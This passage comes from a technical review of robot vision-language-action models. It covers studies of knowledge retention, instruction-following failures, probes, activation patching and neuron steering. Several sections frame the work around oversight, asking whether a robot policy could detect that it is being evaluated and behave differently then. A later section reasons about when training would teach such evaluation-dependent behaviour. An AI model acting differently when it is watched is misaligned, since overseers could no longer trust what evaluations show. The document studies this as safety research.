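Only the learning signal stops at the border. In operation, the expert still receives the backbone's internal states.

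In one of Physical Intelligence's tests of its own method, a robot with an ordinary action expert is told to put a spoon into a dish container but picks up a piece of trash. The insulated version follows the instruction much better. On a table-clearing task, insulated training needed 7.5 times fewer steps than π0. For grasping unfamiliar objects, however, adding web data gave the largest improvement, and insulation helped significantly when there was no web data. Dalal and colleagues rebuilt the combination of insulation and co-training on a much smaller model, with a backbone of half a billion parameters. It averaged 48.5% on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated test with altered objects, positions and wording, while plain imitation reached 61.0%. This is a weak test of the original method because the model was much smaller and Dalal and colleagues were comparing it with a rival method of their own.

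### Movements written as ordinary language

Hancock and colleagues change the robot data to suit the VLM. Their model, VLM2VLA, first writes a subtask such as "move to object", then a rough description such as "move down and slightly forward", and finally the distances as ordinary numbers. They used Google's Gemini model to rewrite an existing set of demonstrations in this form.

The new data resemble text the VLM already handles, so small changes are enough to learn them. The researchers use Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A. The layer then computes with W + BA.

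VLM2VLA keeps over 85% of the original model's performance on questions about images. The score on MMMU, a test with college-level questions, fell from 46.0 to 42.7. The researchers also tested VLM2VLA on a real arm, asking it to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character missing from the robot data. It succeeded in 60% of 30 trials, while neither OpenVLA nor a version of OpenVLA that reasons in writing achieved a meaningful success rate. To choose the right object, the model had to use a fact from pretraining, much as RT-2 did with logos.

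VLM2VLA took a median of 6.1 seconds per cycle of action generation, and it controls only the hand's position, not its rotation. A separate Gemini model also determines after each cycle whether the robot should repeat the subtask or go on, so the successes can't be credited to VLM2VLA alone.

### Anchoring to a frozen copy

Dalal and colleagues let the whole backbone adapt but penalise it for drifting. During training, a frozen copy of the original VLM processes the same images and instructions. For each layer, the method compares the two sets of internal states and squares the differences. If some feature has the value 0.8 in the frozen copy and 0.5 in the adapting model, it contributes 0.09 to the penalty before averaging. The full loss is

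L = L_action + λ₁L_anchor + λ₂L_align

where L_action is the imitation error, L_anchor is the average squared difference and the two λs set the weight of the additions. L_align teaches the backbone to name the direction of the movement it is about to make. If the demonstrated hand moves 2 cm to the left and 0.5 cm up, the correct word is "left".

To test the method, the researchers trained a real robot arm with the instruction to pick up a green mug and place it on a plate. Then they put a green and a pink mug on the table and asked for the pink one. After ordinary imitation training, the arm took the green mug in 90% of 20 trials. With the two additional losses, it picked up the pink mug every time but placed it on the plate in only 40% of trials, in a layout it had not seen in training.

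The trials don't establish that training erased colour from the backbone, which is how Dalal and colleagues interpret the arm's choice of the green mug. The arm had only ever fetched the green mug, so it could have learned to ignore the colour word while the backbone still encoded it. In other policies, probes can read the newly requested target even while the arm goes to the old one.

Practice at classification alone doesn't explain why the direction words help. With the correct words, the average on LIBERO-PRO was 71.9%. When the researchers kept the anchoring but scrambled the words, so that "right" might stand for a forward movement, the average was 61.4%, almost the same as for plain imitation. Anchoring without any direction words reached 68.1%, so the wrong words cancelled most of the benefit of anchoring. Knowledge seems to help more when training also connects language with the robot's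 movements.

A related but cruder method helped little on Act2Answer. Kachaev and colleagues trained π0 to keep its middle layers close to the output of a frozen vision model. π0's score on shape rose from 49% to 56%, but its scores on emotion and attribute stayed at chance. A vision model may be the wrong source for facts about what a scene means.

### Merging the weights afterwards

Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, try to repair a VLA after its training is finished. They subtract the VLM's weights from the VLA's in each layer, which gives the total change Δ that robot training made. Singular value decomposition then splits Δ into a sum of simple components, and the method learns how much of each to keep:

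θ_merged = θ_VLM + Σ α_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

σ_k is the size of component k, the vectors u_k and v_k describe its direction, and α_k lies between 0 and 1. The layer matches the original VLM when every α_k is 0 and the VLA when every α_k is 1. If one component mostly ruins captions and another mostly controls the gripper, the method can scale the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.95, whereas simple averaging would halve both.

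Mixing PaliGemma and the policy π0-FAST half-and-half throughout produced a model that never completed a robot task. Using separate coefficients worked much better for π0.5. On VQAv2, a test with questions about photographs, PaliGemma scores 53.8%, π0.5 scores 8.2% and the merged model scores 48.7%. The merged model's success rate on three suites of simulated robot tasks from the benchmark LIBERO averaged 90.2%, compared with 91.3% for π0.5. The results for π0-FAST were weaker, with the merged model scoring 28.9% on VQAv2 and losing about nine points on the robot tasks.

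Merging therefore restored the model's ability to answer questions but did not improve its movements. That isn't surprising, since π0.5 could already do these tasks and none of them required the recovered knowledge. Aissi and colleagues did not test unfamiliar tasks or real robots, so it remains unknown whether the merged model could use a restored fact to choose a movement.

### Whether a correct answer predicts a correct movement

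An experiment by Hancock and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a model can use a fact in its actions when it can state that fact in text. They trained a second version of VLM2VLA on the same data with the same method, but replaced the digits in its movements with the ten tokens the VLM was least likely to use. The two versions were about equally good at answering questions, and the one with unusual tokens scored higher on five of twelve tests. But the version with unusual tokens succeeded in only 30% of the Ash Ketchum trials, half the rate of the version that writes ordinary numbers.

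The researchers take this as a sign that the model's knowledge is poorly connected to the tokens it uses to move. Some of the difference may instead come from weaker control, because the version with unusual tokens also did worse on other tasks, especially complicated ones. But the text scores alone would not have predicted a difference this large.

The frozen backbone in Dalal and colleagues' experiments is a more extreme case. It kept all of the VLM's knowledge but reached only 43.1% on LIBERO-PRO. The same model trained with plain imitation reached 61.0%, although it lost nearly all of its ability to answer GQA questions.

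A policy can also lose the ability to answer questions in text but still act on the right answer. Hancock and colleagues found that OpenVLA scored zero on ten of twelve question-answering tests, so robot training had largely removed its ability to write answers. In Act2Answer, the same policy put the cube on the right colour in 89% of episodes, which shows it could still tell colours apart well enough to act on them. A VLA that produces nonsense when asked about evaluations might likewise retain some representation of them.

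Text answers are still some evidence of whether a robot can use what its model knows when it moves. The arm could have found the right object only by luck if the VLM had not known the cartoon character, and anchoring improved both GQA accuracy and robot success.

### Resistance to forgetting concerns skills

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) seems to contradict all this. The researchers trained π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on ten simulated tasks, one after another, and tested how well each policy could still do the earlier ones. They measured forgetting as the average drop in a task's success rate after the policy had learned it. For example, if a policy succeeds in 90% of trials at first, then in 80% and 70% after learning two more tasks, the average drop is 15 percentage points.

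The policies also trained on stored examples from old tasks while learning each new one, a method called experience replay. With 20% of the old data stored, GR00T's success dropped by 2.7 points on average and π0's rose by 1.6, while a small policy without pretraining lost 24.5 points. With 2% stored, the pretrained policies lost about 10 to 20 points and the small ones about 40 to 50.

Replay is essential to this result. Without it, performance on one set of tasks dropped by an average of 70 points for π0 and 75 for GR00T. π0's performance also collapsed when the researchers stored very little old data, but the model needed only about 6 to 11% of the original training steps to regain its best performance on an old task. They conclude that the backbone retains knowledge that is no longer visible in its behaviour.

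"Knowledge" here means whatever helps the robot carry out a practised task, such as putting a particular bowl on a plate. The researchers measured success at manipulation and did not ask the models factual questions. Their result is compatible with Act2Answer, where π0, one of the policies that resisted forgetting, acted reliably only in the colour category.

Replay protected the skills that the stored examples exercised. If co-training protects facts in the same way, its captions and questions about objects would do little to protect the model's knowledge of evaluations.

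## Changing the instruction in a fixed scene: the new target is encoded but the arm goes to the old one

OpenVLA's results on Act2Answer suggest that a policy can hold the right answer internally while the arm does something else. A more direct test is to keep the scene the same, change the instruction, and see whether the arm moves differently. If naming a visible object often fails to redirect the arm, a fact about oversight, which names no object, is less likely to affect where the arm goes.

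### Asking for the milk in the ketchup scene

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Encoded but Not in Control*, using LIBERO-Object, a set of ten simulated tasks. Each scene contains six groceries and a basket, and training pairs each scene with one of the groceries as the target. They changed the grocery named in the instruction, for example replacing "ketchup" with "milk" in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", but kept the objects and the robot's starting position the same. The milk was visible, within reach and present in the training data.

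They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which are robot policies that also learn to predict how a scene will change. They counted an approach when the arm made a committed move towards an object or tried to handle it, and a completion when the arm finished the task with that object.

| Setting | Policy | Requested object: approached | Requested object: completed | Old target: approached | Old target: completed |
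|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

A policy that chose one of the six groceries at random would go to the requested one in about 17% of trials, and all the policies did worse. They also handled the old target competently, so clumsiness can't explain the result. INT-ACT's high intention scores seem to conflict with this result, but its basic scenes contained no second object that the policy had learned to pick up.

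In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had already found the same pattern with a broader set of tasks. Their test suite, LIBERO-CF, gives policies 50 new instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and completed the requested task in 13.2%, but it completed the old task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that produces continuous actions, completed the requested task in 0.4% of trials and the old one in 78.6%.

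Fang and colleagues then removed the old target from 15 of these tasks and kept the instructions the same. Across three policies, the average rate of touching the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the average rate of task completion rose from 20% to 40%. Some of this improvement could be luck, since there were fewer objects to choose from. But it suggests that the policies could often connect the word with the right object, and that they went to the familiar object instead because it was there.

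### Random words and missing instructions

To check whether the policies had stopped using language, Jiang and colleagues replaced object names with random nouns, or the whole instruction with a random sentence like "The purple whale is resting next to the umbrella". They counted how often each policy still completed the original task. The table compares LIBERO-Object with LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share the same scene, so the images alone don't show which one to do.

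| Policy | Tasks | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| π0.5 | Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Object | 98.5% | 94.4% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Goal | 97.5% | 75.2% | 4.0% |
| FastWAM | Object | 100.0% | 92.6% | 87.0% |
| FastWAM | Goal | 97.0% | 49.0% | 4.8% |
| LingBot-VA | Object | 99.6% | 83.4% | 49.2% |
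| LingBot-VA | Goal | 97.2% | 61.4% | 12.0% |

Random sentences lowered success for every policy, so language has an effect. The results for random nouns are harder to interpret because the researchers replaced only words on a list of 45 object names, which lacks "ketchup", "milk" and "stove". In the ketchup scene, the instruction could still name the ketchup. On LIBERO-Goal, "put the bowl on the stove" could become "put the volcano on the stove", which the policy may still be able to tell apart from the other nine instructions. A policy can use an instruction as a label for a practised task without using the meaning of each word.

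Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, removed the instruction. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.0% of trials, while π0.5 fell from 91.0% to 31.6% and the small policy SmolVLA fell from 89.2% to zero. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 5.8% of trials. Fang and colleagues measured 56.6% for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object without instructions, so the numbers depend on the setup. Both studies found that policies need language most when the scene doesn't determine the task.

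Grant and colleagues also told π0.5 not to do the task. It did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 26 of 30 under the normal instruction. The test was small, and the policy was trained on instructions to do things, but a prohibition is much closer to a human correction than the name of a grocery is.

The effect of random sentences confirms that experiments on oversight need an irrelevant control sentence, because "You are being evaluated" might disturb a robot in the same way as the sentence about the whale.

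### The requested object is readable

Jiang and colleagues used linear probes to test whether π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 still encode the requested object. They paired each of the ten scenes with six instructions, one for each grocery, for 60 cases. For each layer, they averaged the internal states at the positions that hold the instruction and trained a probe to identify the requested object. The probes identified it almost perfectly on held-out cases, both before and after the policies were fine-tuned on robot data.

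This result rules out a complete loss of the word "milk", but the test is easy to pass. The instructions differ only in the name of the object, and the probes read the positions where that name appears, so they can succeed by recovering the typed word. The probes in Act2Answer had to recover an answer that the instruction left out. As Jiang and colleagues note, high probe accuracy doesn't show that the policy has connected the word with the right object in the image.

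Other probes identified the scene from the same positions with nearly the same accuracy. This result is more informative, because the words "pick up the milk" don't reveal which of several scenes the robot is in. The positions that hold the instruction must therefore also contain information from the images.

Grant and colleagues found the same mismatch between probe results and behaviour in five VLAs. In each model, a probe on the late layers classified the prompt with over 99% accuracy as, for example, a correct instruction, an empty one or the kind of prohibition that π0.5 did not follow.

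### Action predictions read out layer by layer

A readable word might still have no effect on the calculation of the movement. Jiang and colleagues tested this with an action lens, which shows what a policy would output if its computation ended early. After each layer, they pass the internal state through the policy's own output stage and obtain a provisional movement. They do this at every denoising step, the steps in which the policy turns noise into an action, and compare the result with the movement for the original instruction:

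D = (1/d)‖â_q − â_orig‖²

Here â_q is the provisional movement under the changed instruction, â_orig is the provisional movement under the original instruction, and d is the number of values in each. The camera images, the robot's state and the random noise are the same in both cases, so any difference comes from the wording of the instruction.

The changed instructions altered the provisional movements in all four policies. Names of objects absent from the scene had the smallest effect, names of other objects in the scene had a larger one, and random sentences generally had the largest. The differences tended to grow in later denoising steps.

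But D measures only the size of a difference. Suppose the original instruction gives a sideways displacement of 0.4 on the policy's internal scale. A changed displacement of 0.1 and one of 0.7 both give D = 0.09, although at most one brings the hand closer to the milk. The evidence is also limited to one successful trial per model. In that trial the arm was following the original instruction, so in the later images it had already moved towards the old target. The action lens shows that the new words enter the calculation, but it can't show how close they came to changing the choice of object.

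### How much the instruction contributes to the action

Jiang and colleagues next estimated how much of the information that reaches the action expert through attention comes from the instruction. For a position i that produces an action and a source position j, such as a word or a patch of an image, they calculate

e_ij = Σ_l Σ_h A_hij (v_hj W_h)

s_ij = ‖e_ij‖ / Σ_j′ ‖e_ij′‖

The sums run over the layers l and the attention heads h, which are parallel units within each layer. A_hij is the attention weight from position i to position j, v_hj is the list of numbers passed on from j, and W_h is the matrix that converts this list into the head's output. All three vary by layer. The length of e_ij is the contribution of source j, and s_ij is its share of the total. For example, if the instruction, the images and the robot's joint state contributed lengths of 1, 2 and 1, the instruction's share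 would be 25%.

| Setting | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 25.6–27.9% | 18.5–23.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (simulated two-armed robot) | about 1.7% | about 12% |
| Real robot | 9.7% | 13.5% |

The researchers describe these contributions as weak, but their size is poor evidence of whether the instruction controls the arm, because a small contribution can settle a choice that a larger one leaves unchanged. On RoboTwin 2.0, the instruction's share for π0.5 was only about 1.7%, yet a random sentence lowered the policy's success rate from 72.8% to 48.9% in the standard version of the benchmark. On LIBERO, the instruction's share was about fifteen times as large, but π0.5 still approached the old target in 86.5% of the target-replacement trials.

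Jiang and colleagues also show an example in which they changed the target from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the words for the new target stayed on the tomato sauce in the image, and the arm then picked up the tomato sauce. This is only one example, and the attention could be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

### From objects to scenes

Fine-tuning also changes how the internal states are grouped. Jiang and colleagues used UMAP, which plots complicated data as points on a plane, with similar cases close together. In π0.5 before fine-tuning, the points for "milk" lay together whichever scene they came from. After fine-tuning, points in the middle layers lay together by scene, whichever object the instruction named. The first layer still grouped points by object, and the last layer partly did.

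To quantify this change, the researchers broke the internal states down into 12 components. For each component they calculated R², the share of its variation that a simple model can explain, using only the scene (R²_S), only the target (R²_T) or both (R²_ST). The share that only the scene can explain is

U_scene = R²_ST − R²_T

and the share that only the target can explain is U_target = R²_ST − R²_S. Suppose scene and target together explain 90% of a component's variation, the target alone explains 30% and the scene alone 70%. Then U_scene is 60% and U_target is 20%. From the second layer onwards, fine-tuning raised U_scene and lowered U_target for all 12 components.

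This helps explain how a probe can identify the new target perfectly while the arm goes to the old one. A probe can use any direction in the internal states that separates milk from ketchup, even if that direction accounts for little of the overall variation. But the analysis only describes how the states are organised, and Jiang and colleagues say explicitly that their findings don't establish a causal mechanism for the failure.

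### How one task per scene teaches a policy to do without words

The demonstrations are a plausible cause. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a robot policy on images alone, with no instructions. On 24 tasks in the household simulator RoboCasa, it succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. On LIBERO-Object, the vision-only policy did slightly better than the one with instructions, at 99.6% against 98.8%. On LIBERO-Goal, it succeeded in only 9.8% of trials, against 97.4% with instructions. A policy that always did the same one of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks would score about 10%.

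Lian and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Then

π(a|v,ℓ) = p(a|v) × p(ℓ|a,v) / p(ℓ|v)

The term p(a|v) describes which movements usually follow this image, whatever the instruction. The fraction adjusts those probabilities to account for the instruction. Suppose the demonstrations in one scene are split evenly between ketchup and milk. The instruction to fetch the milk has probability 0.5 given the image alone, and probability 1 given that the arm is also moving to the milk. The fraction is therefore 2, which raises that movement's probability from 0.5 to 1. For a movement to the ketchup, the fraction is 0.

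If every demonstration in the scene is about ketchup, the image alone determines the instruction. The fraction's numerator and denominator are then both 1, so π(a|v,ℓ) equals p(a|v). A network can fit these demonstrations perfectly by learning p(a|v), without using the instruction.

Lian and colleagues express the same limit in terms of information:

I(ℓ;a|v) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

The left side is the information the instruction and the action share once the image is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. With ten equally likely instructions, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. With one instruction per scene, it is zero, so in the demonstrations the instruction adds no information about the action beyond what the image provides.

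Training never paired the ketchup scene with a request for milk, so that combination has probability zero and the fraction in the equation is undefined. Strictly, then, the equation doesn't predict what happens when someone makes that request. The network could in principle respond correctly by drawing on its pretraining or on the scene in which it learned to fetch milk, but target replacement shows that these policies usually don't.

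More varied data probably weaken the shortcut. When Lian and colleagues trained on two large collections of real robot demonstrations, the error in predicting the demonstrated actions was 0.13 for the vision-only policy and 0.08 for the one with instructions. The vision-only error is more than 60% higher, so the instructions still helped, although Lian and colleagues call the two values comparable.

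### Activation patching

Probes and attention shares show where information is. Activation patching tests whether an internal state affects the output. Wulff and Cangelosi applied it to the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7:

1. Run the policy with the correct instruction and store its internal states.
2. Run it on the same images with a corrupted instruction and measure the error M of the predicted action.
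3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace the internal state at one layer k with the stored state from the correct run, and measure the error again.

The effect of layer k is

AcP(k) = M(corrupted run with the correct state at k) − M(corrupted run)

If the error is 0.50 in the corrupted run and 0.35 after the replacement, the effect is −0.15. In that case, the state at that layer carries information from the instruction that affects the action.

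Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO's longer tasks and corrupted the instructions in five ways: they inserted synonyms, used more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions, named objects absent from the scene, or deleted the instruction. Reversing directions and deleting the instruction had strong effects in both GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. Synonyms and more general words had weak effects.

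In GR00T N1.7, naming an object absent from the scene had almost the same effect as using a synonym. This suggests that the nouns contributed little to the action whatever they meant, as target replacement also indicates. A weak effect of "fruit" may therefore not be a good sign, even though an apple is a fruit and the arm should do the same thing for both words. Directions such as "left" relate more directly to the arm's path.

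The layer-by-layer results are more reliable for GR00T N1.7 than for π0.5. Patching needs a separate run for every layer, so Wulff and Cangelosi first used attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. They then checked selected layers with real patching. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.946) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.089).

Grant and colleagues extended patching to whole episodes. They recorded the internal states of π0.5's action expert while the robot did one task, then gave the robot a different scene and instruction and overwrote the action expert's states with the recorded ones at every step. Across 1,968 episodes, the robot's movements resembled those of the recorded task 99.6% of the time, and it completed the new task in 2.6% of episodes.

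Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm. The injected states made it do the recorded task in all 26 trials for one pair of tasks, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks swapped roles. It never did so without injection. When they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, even if nothing was there. They conclude that the expert's states encode a path to fixed coordinates rather than a general concept of the task.

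This conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. They overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer expert, so almost no computation remained for the new images to correct the path. States that close to the output probably encode a nearly finished movement. Their results for the VLM side are more relevant to language. In four of the five VLAs, changing the states at the instruction positions restored the choice of task without any written instruction, while random changes didn't. Information at those positions can therefore control the action, even though requesting a new object often doesn't redirect the arm.

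### How much better data and training recover

These failures may come from narrow fine-tuning, which would make them weak evidence about VLAs in general. Results on LIBERO-Goal support this explanation, since policies that learn ten tasks in one scene follow the instructions for those tasks almost perfectly. If narrow data are the main cause, adding different instructions for the same scene should help.

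Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *CAST* without recording new demonstrations. For instance, they take a recording of a robot driving straight down a walkway and ask a VLM what else the robot could have done there. The VLM proposes an instruction such as "turn right at the orange table" and a simple command such as "turn right". A smaller policy that has learned only simple commands then generates the matching movement, which the researchers add to the recording as an alternative ending. The training data now contain similar images with different instructions and actions.

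Glossop and colleagues motivate the method with a lower bound on how much the words reveal about the action:

I(a;ℓ|o) ≥ H(c|o) − H(c|ℓ,o)

Here o is the image and c is the simple command. If four commands are equally common at some point on the route, H(c|o) is 2 bits. If each full instruction ℓ determines its command, H(c|ℓ,o) is zero, and the instruction must carry at least 2 bits about the action. The researchers acknowledge that the link between this quantity and obedience is only heuristic.

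In navigation tests with 27 prompts in three environments, the method doubled the success rate achieved with the original data. Glossop and colleagues give the improvement as 27%, presumably meaning percentage points, and report the same figure for a robot arm that had to choose among several objects.

LangForce keeps the existing demonstrations and changes the training objective. It adds 64 learned tokens to the VLM, and the action expert receives only the internal states at these tokens. Each training example runs through the network twice, once with the tokens before the instruction, so that they contain information only from the image, and once with the tokens after it. The loss is

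L = (1 − λ)L_post + λL_prior − βL_LLR

L_post is the error of the actions predicted from image and instruction, L_prior is the error of those predicted from the image alone, and λ and β set the weights. The last term rewards the network when the tokens make the instruction easier to predict:

L_LLR = log p(ℓ|v,H) − log p(ℓ|v)

H stands for the token states from the image-only run. If these states raise the probability of the instruction from 0.2 to 0.4, the term is log 2, or about 0.69. The theory behind this step is weak, because states computed from the image alone can't contain information about the instruction that the image lacks. The term may help for a different reason than the derivation suggests.

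The method raised average success on four SimplerEnv tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%, though the extra tokens alone account for 2.3 points of that gain. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. When a real arm had to fetch one of four vegetables that it had learned in the same scene, successes rose from 71 to 97 in 120 trials. With a block whose colour wasn't in the arm's own demonstrations, successes rose only from 2 to 9 in 30. Lian and colleagues didn't test whether their method redirects the arm in a scene that training had tied to a single target.

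The LangForce paper also reports that after ordinary robot training, the model answered a mathematics question with gibberish, while the LangForce version solved it. The paper suggests that a network's language ability deteriorates when its actions don't depend on words. It shows only a couple of examples, but if this is right, training that makes movement depend on words could also help the model retain facts.

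Fang and colleagues tested their own remedy directly on conflicting instructions. Counterfactual Action Guidance leaves the trained policy unchanged and calculates two actions at each step, one with the instruction and one without:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Suppose the arm would move 4 cm to the left given the image alone, and 3 cm to the left given the image and the instruction. The instruction has shifted the movement 1 cm to the right. With ω = 1 the arm still moves 3 cm to the left, but with ω = 5 it moves 1 cm to the right. The method can help only if the instruction already shifts the action in the correct direction.

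| π0.5 on LIBERO-CF | Touches requested object | Completes requested task | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Guidance, same policy without its instruction | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Guidance, separate vision-only policy | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

The improvement confirms that the unguided policy contained usable information about the requested object. But even with the better form of guidance, π0.5 completed the old task more often than the requested one. OpenVLA-OFT's completion rate for the requested task rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

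The objection that narrow data causes the failure is therefore largely right, but the failure still matters. Developers commonly fine-tune a general policy for a particular robot and set of tasks, and a policy that stops following instructions as a result can still score above 90% on the standard tests.

### Facts that no demonstration depends on

These experiments show that being able to read information from a VLA's internal states is not evidence that the information affects how the robot moves. Even if a probe could detect there that the current run is an evaluation, that fact might affect the movement as little as the word "milk" did.

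A further point is an inference, since none of these studies involved oversight. A fact that is never needed to predict the demonstrated actions gets little training pressure to control them. Let f stand for whether somebody scored a demonstration. Given the image and the instruction, f tells us about the action only as much as

I(f;a|v,ℓ) = H(a|v,ℓ) − H(a|v,ℓ,f)

If people steered the robot the same way whether or not anyone kept score, the two terms are equal and the result is zero. More varied scenes and instructions wouldn't change this. That variety helps with objects because different words go with different movements, but here the movements are the same. f would be useful for prediction only if the data paired the same scene and instruction with different movements depending on whether someone was keeping score. Training on such data would amount to training the robot to behave differently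 under evaluation.

However, training that only weakly pushes a policy to use a fact doesn't by itself teach the policy to ignore it. If no demonstration mentions scoring, imitation doesn't teach the policy to move the same way when an instruction does mention scoring.

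## Activation steering: internal directions for words such as "fast" and "up" that move the arm

When researchers asked for the milk in the ketchup scene, the policy encoded the new word, but the word usually didn't affect the arm's movement. In activation steering, researchers change the policy's internal states while it runs, keep the instruction and scene the same, and measure whether the movement changes. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, using neurons they had matched to words such as "slow" and "up". If strengthening a "slow" neuron slows the arm, then internal states that the backbone associates with a word can affect movement even when the word isn't in the instruction.

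### From neurons to words

The method uses the feedforward layers, which alternate with the attention steps in a transformer. Each feedforward layer has thousands of neurons. Neuron i has an activation m_i, which depends on the input, and a value vector w_i, a list of numbers that is the same for every input. The layer adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its activation:

FFN(x) = Σ m_i w_i

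1. Project the value vectors onto the vocabulary. A value vector has the same length as the internal state from which the model predicts its next token, so the model's output stage can turn it into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens show what the neuron promotes. One vector in OpenVLA has "up", "Up" and an action token among its top five.
2. Group the neurons by meaning. The researchers collect neurons whose top tokens express the same idea, either by hand or with an algorithm that compares the tokens' embeddings.
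3. Overwrite the activations. While the policy runs, they replace the activation of every neuron in the group with a fixed number α, the steering strength.
4. Measure the movement and compare it with runs under other conditions.

Häon and colleagues first checked whether robot training had preserved such meanings. They drew ten value vectors at random from each layer of π0 and of PaliGemma, the VLM it came from, and looked for those with at least four related tokens among their top 30. Such vectors were similarly common in both models. This is compatible with π0's poor results on Act2Answer, because a neuron can still promote related words even when the policy can't use them to choose a picture.

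### A "slow" direction in numbers

Suppose the internal state has only three numbers. The first is the score of the action token for a 4 cm step, the second is the score of the action token for a 1 cm step, and the third is the score of the word "slow". The policy outputs whichever action token scores higher.

Let the state be (2.0, 1.0, 0.3), so the arm moves 4 cm. One neuron has the value vector (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5). Its highest score is for "slow", so a researcher labels it a "slow" neuron. Its activation is 0.5. Overwriting this with α = 10 changes the state by

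(10 − 0.5) × (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5) = (−0.95, 1.9, 4.75)

The new state is (1.05, 2.9, 5.05), and the arm moves 1 cm. With α = 1, the first two numbers would be 1.95 and 1.1, and the arm would still move 4 cm. In this example, the movement changes from 4 cm to 1 cm once α exceeds about 3.8.

A neuron with the value vector (0.1, 0.1, 0.5) also has "slow" as its top token, but it raises both action scores equally and leaves the step at 4 cm. The label comes from the third number and the movement from the first two, so only an experiment can show whether a "slow" neuron slows the arm. In a real network, later layers also process the change before it reaches the output.

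### Fast, slow and up in the simulator

Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks with several steps each. They picked groups of 10 or 20 "fast" neurons and "slow" neurons, tried steering strengths from 2 to 20, and ran each setting ten times per task. The hand moved 27.73% farther on average with "fast" neurons than with "slow" ones, and 148.54% farther in the most extreme setting. All ten comparisons they report were statistically significant, but the differences ranged from 0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so some were tiny.

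Häon and colleagues then compared "up" neurons from different parts of the network. The average displacement was 0.007 with neurons from the first half, 0.086 with neurons from the second half and 0.098 with neurons from all layers, which suggests that the later layers matter most. But they measured displacement along the y axis, whereas later work on LIBERO measures height along z. Unless they labelled the axes differently, it is unclear whether the "up" neurons raised the arm.

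The speed comparison sets "fast" neurons against "slow" ones, with no random neurons as a control, so it can't show how much of the effect any strong disturbance would have caused. The paper also gives no success rates, so a longer distance could come from an arm that swings wildly and drops the mug.

### Low and slow on a UR5 arm

The experiments on a real UR5 arm included the missing control. The policy was π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens instead of using an action expert. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned it on two small sets of their own recorded demonstrations. In 75 demonstrations, a person steered the arm to put a toy penguin in a basket, carrying it low, at medium height or high. In another 120, the arm put a toy seal on a plate at slow, medium or fast speed. The instructions never mentioned height or speed.

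For each word, the researchers overwrote six neurons with a strength of 10. They compared this with no steering, with six random neurons at the same strength, and with adding the word to the instruction, as in "low place penguin in basket". They ran each condition ten times.

Steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and steering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest steps. Steering random neurons made little difference, and adding the words to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. But steering the "high" and "fast" neurons changed the movement little. Häon and colleagues suggest this is because the policy may already have treated its normal path as high and fast, but they didn't test this explanation.

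Only the height experiment changed how the real arm moved. In the speed experiment, the researchers calculated an action for every condition at each step but executed only the unsteered action. The conditions are easy to compare because each received the same images. However, the arm never ran under "slow" steering, so it is unknown whether the task would still have succeeded.

The labels were also imprecise. Two of the six "low" neurons had "high" among their top tokens, so they may relate to height in general. Three of the six "slow" neurons had "safe" as their main word, and two of the six "fast" neurons had "risk". Häon and colleagues warn that a group can mix different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck".

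### Adjusting the strength while the arm moves

A fixed strength keeps pushing the arm up even when it has to reach into a microwave. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore let a controller adjust the strength during the task. Their first version is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering. It compares the current height or speed with a target and sets

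α_t = 4e_t + 0.5 Σ e_τ + (e_t − e_{t−1})

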